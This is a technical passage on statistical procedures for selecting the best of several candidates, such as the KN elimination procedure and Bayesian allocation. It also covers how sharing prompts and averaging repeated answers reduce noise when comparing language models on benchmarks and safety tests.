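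Clark and Yang's procedure needed many of its extra runs because its first stage was so small. Ten runs give a poor estimate of a variance, and the largest of ten such estimates (one for each pair) will usually be much too high. A small first stage also raises t. If the first stage were large enough to measure the variances accurately, and all of them were equal, the procedure would need only about 8% more runs than Nelson and Matejcik's for five candidates.

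The figure of 325 is also higher than the formula suggests. Total runs should be proportional to the variance, so the 1,178 second-stage runs at variance 4 imply about 257 at variance 1, which would still be three and a half times as many as Nelson and Matejcik's procedure took. Chick and Inoue's own Bayesian procedures can stop running weak candidates after the first stage, and most of them beat both of the other procedures on the same budgets in these tests.

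Most of the wrong selections were probably harmless, since the runner-up was well within δ of the best. But a procedure that guarantees picking the best candidate when it leads by δ does not always guarantee picking one within δ of the best when several are close. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have found counterexamples, although Bechhofer's original procedure provides both guarantees.

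### KN: dropping candidates one by one

Clark and Yang's procedure and Nelson and Matejcik's procedure both fix the sample size after the first stage, even if one candidate soon turns out to be far behind. Kim and Nelson's KN procedure (2001) checks the results after every item and drops candidates along the way. Goldsman and colleagues describe it as follows.

1. Choose α, δ and n₀, and calculate

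$$\eta=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{2\alpha}{k-1}\right)^{-2/(n_0-1)}-1\right],\qquad h^2=2\eta(n_0-1).$$

2. Run all k candidates on the same n₀ items and calculate the variance of the paired differences, S²ᵢₗ, for every pair, as Clark and Yang do.

3. After r items, calculate an allowance for each remaining pair:

$$W_{il}(r)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\delta}{2r}\left(\frac{h^2S_{il}^2}{\delta^2}-r\right)\right\}.$$

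Drop candidate i if its average is more than Wᵢₗ(r) below that of any remaining candidate l.

4. If one candidate remains, select it. Otherwise run all the remaining candidates on one more shared item and return to step 3. Let N be the largest value of h²S²ᵢₗ/δ², rounded down. If more than one candidate is left after N + 1 items, select the one with the highest average.

The allowance is wide at first, when averages are unreliable, and shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. Its starting width is proportional to the variance of the paired differences, so sharing items makes it easier to drop a candidate at every stage.

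Suppose an evaluator compares four models with α = 0.05, n₀ = 20 and δ = 0.02, scoring 1 for safe behavior and 0 for a failure. Then 2α/(k − 1) is 0.0333, η is 0.2152 and h² is 8.18. In the earlier example of a thousand scenarios, the difference between two models had a variance of 0.077 with separate scenarios and 0.040 with shared ones. Rounding these to 0.08 and 0.04, and assuming that every pair is alike, gives

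$$\frac{8.18\times0.08}{0.02^2}\approx1{,}636\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8.18\times0.04}{0.02^2}\approx818.$$

Sharing the scenarios cuts the maximum from about 1,636 items per model to 818.

The rule for dropping a model is simpler as a count of passes, which we get by multiplying the allowance by r. If the variance is 0.08, the procedure drops a model once it trails a remaining rival by more than 16.36 − 0.01r passes. If the variance is 0.04, the threshold is 8.18 − 0.01r passes.

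| Items so far | Passes behind that eliminate a model, variance 0.08 | Variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 400 | 13 | 5 |
| 800 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 1 | finished |

The two limits for a pair of models, one for each model falling behind, form a triangle when plotted against the number of items. Sampling continues while the running difference stays inside the triangle. If the running difference followed the true gap exactly, a model 2 points behind the best would drop out after about 546 items with variance 0.08 and 273 with variance 0.04. A model 4 points behind would drop out after about 328 and 164 items, respectively. Real results fluctuate around these figures.

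For the same four models with variance 0.04, Nelson and Matejcik's procedure would use about 440 items per model and Clark and Yang's about 527. KN's maximum is 818, so it can use more items than either if two models are almost equally good. When the gaps between models are clear, KN saves items by finishing sooner and by dropping weaker models early.

KN still requires the evaluator to choose δ. Hong and colleagues describe a later procedure by Fan, Hong and Nelson that doesn't need δ. It also eliminates candidates according to the variance of paired differences, but its limits widen as the sample grows, so it can keep sampling until it resolves even a very small gap. As a result, it needs many more items than KN when the gap is larger. With four models and a variance of 0.04, it would eliminate a model 2 points behind after roughly 1,750 items, compared with 273 for KN.

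### Scores of 0 or 1

The guarantees of all these procedures assume that scores are normally distributed. Tsai and Nelson (2008) explain that KN approximates the running sum of paired differences as Brownian motion with drift, a continuous random path with a steady trend. When models can only pass or fail an item, a single paired difference is far from normal, but the sum of many can be close enough if it includes enough discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails.

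The 20-item first stage in the worked example is therefore much too small. If two models have different outcomes on 4% of items, 20 items will include an average of 0.8 discordant items, and 44% of the time they will include none. The estimated variance and the allowance are then both zero, so the next disagreement eliminates one of the two models. If no pair of models disagrees in the first stage, KN stops at once with a tie. The smallest nonzero variance estimate possible with 20 items is 0.05, which results from one discordant item.

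A larger first stage solves most of this problem. With n₀ = 400, the evaluator can expect about 16 discordant items per pair. The variance estimate is also more reliable, which lowers h² from 8.18 to 6.86 and the maximum from 818 items to 687. But the procedure can't eliminate any model before item 400, however bad it is.

Goldsman and colleagues suggest batching, which means treating the average of several consecutive results as one observation. Batch averages are closer to normal than single results, and moderate departures from normality do little harm. But if 4% of items are discordant, a batch of 50 contains only two on average, and a first stage of 20 such batches takes 1,000 items. That is more than KN's maximum of 818 for single items, so batching is better suited to simulations in which extra runs take almost no time or computation.

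The evaluator could also keep updating the variance estimate as more results arrive, as a variant called KN++ does. However, *Performance of Variance Updating Ranking and Selection Procedures*, by Malone, Kim and colleagues, describes the proof for KN++ as covering only independent systems, which excludes shared inputs.

Dependence between one item and the next is a more serious problem than non-normal scores. These newer procedures allow for the correlation that sharing creates between different candidates' scores on the same item, but they still assume that each candidate's scores on different items are independent. Goldsman and colleagues warn that the procedures perform much worse when those scores are dependent. In one of Chen's tests, where each result had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, Rinott's procedure with separate random numbers chose correctly 93.71% of the time,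 below its 95% target. The variant that samples trailing candidates less was correct only 71.13% of the time.

Safety tests can have the same problem if many of their scenarios come from one template. A model may behave the same way in all ten versions of a blackmail scenario, in which case the ten results provide little more information than one. The evaluator can average each model's ten results and treat the average as one observation, so that n₀ and N count templates instead of scenarios.

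## Should every candidate be run on the same items when the budget is limited?

Candidates still in contention should usually run on the same items, but one that is clearly losing can stop early. Pairing works only on items where both candidates have a result, which is a reason to give every candidate the same list. But it is more efficient to give more runs to candidates whose scores vary a lot or whose averages are close to the leader's. With 4,000 runs, an evaluator could give ten models 400 items each, or give the two leaders 1,500 each and the other eight 125 each.

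### Two candidates and a fixed number of runs

Suppose the budget pays for T runs, which all cost the same. The candidates' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation of ρ on shared items. If both candidates run on the same T/2 items, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)}{T}.$$

With separate items, the best split gives each candidate runs in proportion to its standard deviation, and the variance is (σ₁ + σ₂)²/T. Setting the paired variance below this and collecting terms shows that equal paired samples win when

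$$\rho>\frac{(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}{4\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the two models' standard deviations are equal, any positive correlation is enough to favor shared items. If one standard deviation is twice the other, the correlation must exceed 1/8, and if it is three times the other, 1/3. For the two models that failed 3% and 5% of a thousand scenarios, the threshold is 0.015, and their correlation was about 0.5.

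When each result is a pass or a fail, two models' standard deviations differ greatly only if their failure rates do. In the sandbox test described earlier, Mythos 5.2 failed 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 failed 39%. Shared scenarios would estimate the gap between them more precisely only if their correlation exceeded the threshold of 0.29, but it can't exceed 0.22, even if Mythos 5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed. Separate scenarios, with about three quarters of the runs going to Mythos 5, would therefore be better, though a gap of 36 points is obvious under either design.

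Price differences also count against pairing, because an evaluator using separate items can buy extra runs of the cheaper model. If two models have equal standard deviations but one costs ten times as much per run, the correlation between their scores must exceed about 0.21, rather than 0, for pairing to give a more precise comparison on the same budget.

### Overlapping samples of different sizes

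The evaluator can also compromise by running both candidates on some items and the noisier one on extra items. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling*, worked out the best split for this design. Let candidate 1 be the noisier one, with N₁ items, and let candidate 2 run on N₂ of those same items. The variance of the difference between their averages is

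$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{N_2}-\frac{2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{N_1}.$$

The covariance term has N₁ in the denominator because candidate 1's extra items have no partner and dilute the overlap. With c = σ₁/σ₂, the best ratio is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=\sqrt{c(c-2\rho)},$$

unless 2ρ is at least c − 1/c, in which case equal numbers are best. When c = 2, that requires a correlation of 0.75, far above the 1/8 at which equal pairing starts to beat separate items.

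The table shows what the compromise gains when σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1. The variances are multiplied by T.

| Correlation | Separate items, best split | Same items, equal split | Overlapping items, best split | Noisier candidate's share of runs in the overlapping design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 67% |
| 0.125 | 9 | 9 | 8.24 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 5.83 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

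At a correlation of 0.5, the best split lowers the variance by only about 3% compared with running both candidates on the same items. Equal numbers are therefore a reasonable default for two candidates, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate anything in advance.

Varying the number of runs per candidate helps more when there are many candidates, because some are not worth many runs. Fu and colleagues propose an approximate rule that sets the numbers of runs so that every rival is the same number of standard errors behind the current leader. Close rivals then get more runs than distant ones. If the correlations between candidates are very high, the rule gives equal numbers. They tested it on ten artificial candidates with true means from 0 to 9 and standard deviations of 6, using 500 runs in total. The table gives the share of correct selections.

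| Correlation | Equal runs | Unequal runs, ignoring correlation | Unequal runs, using correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| 0.2 | 0.808 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.996 |

At a correlation of 0.2, how the runs were distributed mattered more than the correlation. Equal allocation would have needed 910 runs to match the new rule's performance with 500. At a correlation of 0.9, an allocation that ignored the correlation did worse than equal allocation because it left many results unpaired. In a second test with unequal variances, ignoring a correlation of 0.9 reduced the share of correct selections from 0.957 to 0.827.

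### Dropping candidates after a first stage

Another solution is to continue with fewer candidates but give each the same number of runs. In the Bayesian procedures of Chick and Inoue, all candidates run on the same inputs in a first stage. The procedure then picks the subset for which extra runs should improve the decision most, divides the remaining budget equally among its members and runs them on shared inputs again. One version measures the improvement by the chance of selecting the best candidate, and another by the expected loss from selecting a worse one. Five candidates have 31 possible subsets, but a shortcut that checks at most ten did slightly better than checking them all.

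The later runs also improve the estimates for candidates the procedure has dropped. Suppose models A and B both run on the first 100 items, and then only A runs on 300 more. A passes 90% of the first 100 items but 94% of all 400, so the first 100 were probably harder than average. If the models' scores are positively correlated, those items were probably hard for B too, and comparing the raw averages would understate B's performance relative to A's. The missing-data analysis corrects for this by adding β times A's 4-point rise to B's average, where β is the covariance of the two models' scores divided by the variance of A's. If β is 0.5 and B passed 88% of its 100 items, its corrected score is 90%.

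Chick and Inoue tested the procedures on five warehouse restocking policies, where the best policy has the lowest expected cost over 30 periods. The table gives the strength of evidence for the selected policy, measured as the average lower bound on the probability that it is the best.

| Further runs after the first stage | Separate inputs, unequal runs | Shared inputs, all five policies continue | Shared inputs, weak policies dropped |
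|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.676 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| 50 | 0.781 | 0.894 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.828 | 0.928 | 0.983 |
| 150 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.993 |

Shared inputs with no further runs gave slightly stronger evidence than separate inputs with 100 further runs, even though the procedure for separate inputs could favor the more promising policies. Dropping weak policies then added about as much evidence as 100 more runs would have. In Heidelberger and Iglehart's inventory comparisons, sharing inputs saved almost nothing, so its value depends on which policies are compared.

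The Bayesian procedures also needed far fewer runs than the procedures with guarantees. In a version of the problem with 60 periods, one of them needed 310 further runs to reach the same predicted evidence as Nelson and Matejcik's procedure did with 1,025. But the Bayesian procedures don't guarantee any probability of correct selection, and they did worse than Nelson and Matejcik's in an artificial test with a high variance and a correlation of only 0.5. A small first stage can also produce a negative covariance estimate by chance, which distorts the choice of subset. Chick and Inoue recommend a larger first stage if that happens.

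Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, extend the idea to many stages. Their procedure distributes a small batch of runs among the candidates, updates its estimates and repeats until the evidence is strong enough. It runs every candidate on the seeds in the same order, so a candidate's missing results are always at the end of the list. This simplifies the correction for missing data, although the correction is still approximate when the covariances are unknown. An evaluator could do the same by putting the test items in one random order and running each model as far down the list as necessary.

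The usual alternative is to discard every item that lacks a valid score for at least one model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this when comparing language models, keeping 3,140 of 3,671 questions in one medical test and 4,392 of 5,000 in another. The shared set shrinks as models are added. If grading fails more often on certain kinds of answers, discarding those questions could also bias the comparison.

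An evaluator may also have to choose between running another model on an old scenario and adding a new one. Pearce, Poloczek and Branke (2019), in *Bayesian Simulation Optimization with Common Random Numbers*, treat each result as the sum of the candidate's true mean, an offset shared by all candidates run on the same seed (here, the scenario), and a remainder specific to that candidate and seed. If the remainders are small, comparing many candidates on a single seed comes close to identifying the best one. Their method calculates the value of each possible next run and tends to reuse old seeds when the budget is small and add new ones when it is large.

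### Elimination by a similar candidate

In machine learning, the search for the best candidate is usually called best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Most of this research assumes that the experimenter observes one arm at a time. In *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023) instead let the experimenter run any group of candidates on the same item, and their method estimates the covariances along the way.

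In one example with three candidates, B's score is A's score plus a small random amount with mean ε and standard deviation ε. C is independent of both, and its mean is 2ε higher than A's, so C is the best. Showing that A is worse than C takes a number of items proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of items. But the difference between A and B has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the number of items needed to show that A is worse than B doesn't depend on ε. When ε is small, comparing A with B therefore eliminates A with fewer items than comparing it with C, even though C is the best candidate.

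Their main theorem covers scores between 0 and 1. Let μᵢ be candidate i's true mean and Vᵢⱼ the variance of its paired difference with candidate j. With high probability, the algorithm finds the best candidate, and the total number of runs is at most a constant times a logarithmic factor times

$$\sum_{i\neq \text{best}}\ \min_{j:\,\mu_j>\mu_i}\left\{\frac{V_{ij}}{(\mu_j-\mu_i)^2}+\frac{1}{\mu_j-\mu_i}\right\}.$$

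Each term measures how many items it takes to eliminate one candidate, using whichever better candidate can do so with the fewest. Suppose the latest version of a model has a pass rate 2 points higher than the old version's, and their results differ on only 2% of items. The best of the three candidates is an unrelated model, whose pass rate is 3 points higher than the old version's but whose results differ from it on 20% of items. The expression in braces is about 99 for the latest version and 255 for the best model. The latest version would therefore eliminate the old one with about 40% as many items as the best model would need, despite its smaller lead.

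The latest version may have been eliminated by then. KN, the procedure that checks results after every item, lets any remaining candidate eliminate another but stops running candidates once they are eliminated. Saad and colleagues keep running a candidate eliminated at round t until round 82t, in case it can still eliminate others. If eliminated candidates stop at once, their bound compares each candidate with the best one instead of with whichever better candidate is easiest to tell apart from it.

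Continuing a beaten model from item 100 to item 8,200 makes no sense in most AI tests. The elimination rule is also very cautious. After t items, candidate j eliminates candidate i when its average is ahead by more than

$$\tfrac32 w\sqrt{2\hat V_{ij}}+9w^2,\qquad w^2=\frac{\log\left(2K^2t(t+1)/\alpha\right)}{t-1},$$

where K is the number of candidates and α the permitted chance of error. With four models and α = 0.05, the 9w² term alone is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 items and 2.2 points after 10,000, however closely the models' results match. This is the price of a guarantee that doesn't assume normal scores. For tests of ordinary size, the useful part of the result is that a close relative can be the best model to compare against.

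### When correlation works against a candidate

*Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (Zhang and Peng, 2024) analyzes how correlation affects each candidate's chance of finishing with the highest average when there are three or more to select from. The analysis assumes normally distributed scores, correlations of zero or more, and numbers of runs fixed in advance.

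A higher correlation between two candidates directly raises the chance that the one with the higher mean finishes first and lowers the other's chance, because luck is less likely to reverse their order. It also affects how each candidate's comparisons with its rivals depend on one another, and this indirect effect can raise or lower either one's chance. For the best candidate, Zhang and Peng show that the direct effect dominates in large samples if those comparisons aren't too strongly correlated. They expect the same for other top candidates but don't prove it. Overall, correlation should make good candidates more likely to finish first and weak ones less likely.

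They use this result when there are too many candidates to compare at once. They group highly correlated candidates together instead of at random, select the best of each group and then compare the winners. The grouping doesn't have to be exact. In a simplified, symmetric case, they prove that it improves selection within a group as long as it is better than random assignment at putting the group's best candidate with its correlated rivals. An evaluator with hundreds of model variants could therefore start by comparing the variants within each family.

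Correlation can make correct selection less likely when the aim is to find the candidate with the best worst case. In *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, Li, Wan and Hong (2025) simulated ten candidates under five possible input distributions, where lower scores were better. They ranked each candidate by its worst (highest) average across the five distributions. Correct selections became more frequent as the correlation rose when different candidates shared random inputs under the same distribution, but less frequent when one candidate's runs under different distributions shared inputs.

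A weak candidate can get lucky inputs. If all five of its averages use those inputs, even the worst one will look good. If each average uses independent inputs, at least one will probably reveal the weakness. The evidence comes from simulations with one artificial set of means and one simple allocation procedure, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A similar problem could arise if an evaluator tests models in five languages and ranks them by their failure rate in the worst language. Giving every model the same Hindi prompts should help. Translating one set of prompts into all five languages might not, because a set that happens to be easy for a weak model would lower its measured failure rate in every language. Translations are still useful for finding a given model's worst language, because that comparison is within one model.

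### Early elimination of language models

Whether pairing and efficiency conflict depends partly on what the evaluator is paying for. If model answers are cheap but reference answers from human experts are expensive, there is little reason to leave any model out, because one expert label can be used to score every model on that prompt. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) and *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) both save labels by choosing which prompts to annotate rather than which models to drop. The 2025 paper's method found the best model on 23 datasets with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than its strongest competitor. The method's early accuracy depends on whether the best model happens to do well on the first few prompts chosen.

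If model runs are the main expense, dropping weak models saves money. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) describes a method that chooses one model and one test example at a time and avoids spending runs on models that are clearly behind. The method predicts the missing scores from patterns in the observed ones, then corrects the predictions so that their errors don't bias the result. It estimates each model's score rather than paired differences, but its predictions can capture how hard an example is for models in general, which removes some of the noise that pairing would remove.

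Some elimination rules for language models, like Rinott's procedure, ignore the pairing even when every model gets the same prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the model from which another was derived, by counting how often each candidate produces the same token as the suspect. All remaining candidates get the same prompt, but the rule puts a separate margin of error around each one's match rate and drops a candidate only when its range falls entirely below the leader's. After t prompts the margin is

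$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t^2/\alpha)}{2t}}.$$

With α = 0.05, the margin of error on each candidate's score is about 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 prompts, so a candidate must trail by 19 points before it drops out, however correlated the candidates' results are. This may be enough for provenance, where the true parent should match far more often than an unrelated model, but it would waste a lot of prompts when comparing two models whose failure rates differ by 2 points.

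Head-to-head comparisons are always paired, because each one judges which of two models did better. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses them to find the best model when some models cost more to query than others. It assumes that one model beats every other head to head, which held in several real datasets. That model may not have the highest average score, because a head-to-head result records which model won but not by how much.

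*AdaEva* (2026) combines early elimination with comparisons on each item, although its candidates are algorithms written by language models and not the models themselves. All candidates run on a minimum number of shared problems before any can be eliminated. By default, the procedure then ranks the candidates on each problem and tests whether some consistently rank lower, so a problem that is equally hard for every candidate has no effect. Another version uses a paired t-test. The procedure can also stop if several rounds pass without an elimination, so that the budget isn't used up on candidates too similar to separate. If the candidates were language models scored only as pass or fail, most of the ranks would be ties, and only items that some models pass and others fail would help eliminate any.

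## How much precision do shared prompts give when language models are compared?

When two language models answer every question once, sharing the questions typically halves the variance of the difference between their scores, which makes the standard error about 30% smaller. Most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over several answers to each question can reduce the error further, sometimes by more than sharing the questions did. Most of these measurements come from mathematics and programming tests, and the gain varies a lot between pairs of models.

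### Miller's recommendations

Much of the later work builds on five recommendations by Miller. Evaluators should report a standard error with every score and, if the questions come in related groups, calculate it from the groups. They can reduce noise by averaging several answers to each question or, where the test allows it, by using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They should compare two models using the paired differences on each question instead of the two overall scores. Before running a test, they should do a power analysis to check whether it has enough questions to detect the difference they care about.

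Power is the chance of a statistically significant result when a difference of a given size is real. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' pass rates varies from question to question. σ²_A is the average variance of model A's answers to the same question, and K_A is the number of answers it gives to each question. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the first factor is 7.85.

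In Miller's example, each model's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's rates then have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference between them, ω², is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. Because of an arithmetic slip, Miller gives 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, when the correct number is 727.

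That figure assumes that the scores have no prediction noise. If each model answers each question once, σ² is 1/6 for both models and the test needs about 3,630 questions. With ten answers per question from each model, it needs about 1,020.

### Two kinds of noise in a paired difference

Miller gave formulas for the two kinds of noise but few measurements. Wang measured them on more than 100,000 pairs of models. If a(x) and b(x) are the two models' pass rates on question x, the variance of the paired difference is

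$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[a(x)-b(x)\big]}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{E_x\big[\sigma_A^2(x)+\sigma_B^2(x)\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

Sharing the questions reduces only the data noise, unless the models also share their sampling randomness. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise.

Wang's all-pairs method estimates these components for every pair of models on a test, then plots the pairs whose scores are so close that it is unclear which model is better. The plot shows whether the test has a typical noise level and which pairs differ from it.

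Separating the components takes a correction when each model gives only a few answers per question. Suppose two models have identical pass rates on every question, so the true data noise of their difference is zero. With five answers each, one model might pass a question three times and the other twice, and the analyst would mistake this luck for a real difference between them. The correction subtracts it:

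$$\text{data variance}=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\bar A_K-\bar B_K\big]-\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K},$$

where the bars denote averages over K answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang compared estimates from five answers per question with estimates from 1,000. Without the correction, the data variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't help, because the error is in the same direction on each one.

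### Why pairing roughly halves the variance

Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This is also the variance of one model's score on a single question, so the difference has about the same standard error as one model's score. If the models answered separate questions, the variance would be about 2p(1 − p).

A simple theory explains the pattern. Suppose both models have the same pass rate u on each question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are either easy or hard. The variance of u across questions, which is the data noise, is p(1 − p)/2. The average of u(1 − u), which is the prediction noise for one model, is also p(1 − p)/2, so each accounts for half of a model's total variance. Because the two models have the same pass rate on each question,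 pairing removes all the data noise from the difference between their scores. The prediction noise of both models remains and adds up to p(1 − p).

The theory also implies that averaging alone should help as much as pairing alone. This prediction fits Wang's figures for two models that each pass about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Design | Smallest significant difference (points) |
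|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 11 |
| Separate questions, answers averaged | 8 |
| Shared questions, one answer each | 8 |
| Shared questions, answers averaged | 2–4 |

In theory, combining both methods would eliminate the noise. But real models' pass rates differ on some questions, and the last row of the table reflects these differences.

These thresholds apply to the observed gap at the 5% significance level. If the true gap is 8 points, the observed gap will fall below 8 about half the time. With shared questions and one answer each, the true gap must be about 11 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

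The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models near chance level are mostly guessing, so they show little tendency to miss the same questions. The noise is then closer to that of independent results, and pairing adds little precision. Wang also found two outliers among the SWE-bench results, from a system that filtered existing answers instead of generating new ones.

### How much repeated answers add

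On MATH500, the data part of the standard error is typically less than half the prediction part. Variance is the square of the standard error, so prediction noise typically makes up more than 80% of the variance left after pairing. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents fix 500 real software problems. The data part was about a sixth of the prediction part, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

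Wang also publishes noise levels for individual tests. The table gives the smallest significant difference, in percentage points, calculated from each of two rows from February 2026.

| Test | Tasks | Separate tasks, one answer | Shared tasks, one answer | Shared tasks, prediction noise averaged away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

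The last column may be too optimistic for rival models, because two models from different developers will probably differ more in which tasks they can solve than two versions from the same training run. Separating the two kinds of noise takes several answers per task, and the public SWE-bench leaderboard has only one.

Repeated runs by another group support Wang's estimate of the prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from agents built on three models, running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks. One agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% across runs. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points, and Wang's table implies about 1.3. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes the group's power analysis, detecting a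 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures cover only prediction noise, because every run used the same tasks.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

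The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' figures are for a single model's score. That score includes all the luck of how hard the test's questions are, which repetition can't reduce. In Wang's table, too, averaging lowers the standard error of one model's SWE-bench Verified score only from 2.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the luck in question difficulty cancels in a paired difference, so prediction noise makes up a much larger share of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also had less prediction noise to remove because they used a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

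If new questions cost nothing, an evaluator should ask as many as possible and collect one answer to each, because every new question reduces both kinds of noise. When questions are expensive, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of answers per question is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{\text{prediction variance}}{\text{data variance}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}.$$

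For a single model in the test, the variance ratio was about 0.28, so if a question costs as much as 25 answers, the formula gives about three answers per question. For a paired difference on MATH500, the ratio is above 4, so if a question costs 25 times as much as one answer from each model, the formula gives at least ten answers per question.

### When averaging helps less

Prediction noise doesn't always make up most of the variance left after pairing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. On the first of four datasets, the errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. If every answer has the same variance, pairing removes 59% of the variance, and prediction noise accounts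 for about 23% of what remains. On the other three datasets, it accounts for between 22% and 42%. The rest comes from consistent differences between the models on particular questions, which collecting more answers per question won't remove.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for averaging over repeated answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes 0 or 1 and the data variance of its score rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the total noise, and averaging can no longer remove any of it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a programming test. Most of the noise was data noise at temperature 0.2 and prediction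 noise at 0.8, but the total barely changed.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its results at temperature 0 still varied between runs, partly because of small numerical differences in the software's calculations.

Repeating a prompt word for word doesn't show how much its wording affects the answers. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from one model to a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. If two models receive the same wording, any effect it has on both cancels when their scores are compared, but an advantage it gives only one of them remains, however many answers to that wording the evaluator averages.

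Averaging also measures something slightly different, the expected score of a single try. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, but if a program can check the answers and the models can keep trying, A will eventually solve every question and B only half.

All of Wang's measurements come from tests that score correctness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the same design for a safety comparison, with eight responses from each of four models to 200 prompts. When estimating uncertainty by resampling, the analyst has to keep all the models' responses to a prompt together, or the estimate will miss the covariance between models. The balance between data noise and prediction noise could differ between safety and correctness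 tests. There is little prediction noise to average away if a model's failures come from a few prompts that cause failure every time, but a lot if they come from many prompts that each cause failure occasionally. A pilot with a few repeated responses per prompt can distinguish the two cases.

### How strongly models' errors overlap

If two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them by a share equal to their correlation. The p(1 − p) rule corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, about the same as in the earlier example of a thousand safety scenarios. The correlation varies widely across other tests.

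*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured how often models misclassified the same documents. On one task, both models in a pair misclassified an average of 52% of the documents that at least one of them misclassified. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. If the models made errors equally often, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors.

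*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors are correlated partly because, when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

The gain can also differ greatly between pairs of models on the same test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The table shows how much pairing would reduce the standard error in each case, assuming equal variances.

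| Comparison | Correlation | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Response drift, Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 6% |
| Numerical estimates, small models | 0.59 | 36% |
| Document classification | about 0.6 | about 36% |
| Forecasting errors, average of three pairs | 0.77 | 52% |
| Response drift, similar group | 0.90 | 68% |

Some studies of correlated errors measure how often models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This matters when combining their answers by majority vote, but a pass-or-fail comparison depends only on whether the models fail the same questions.

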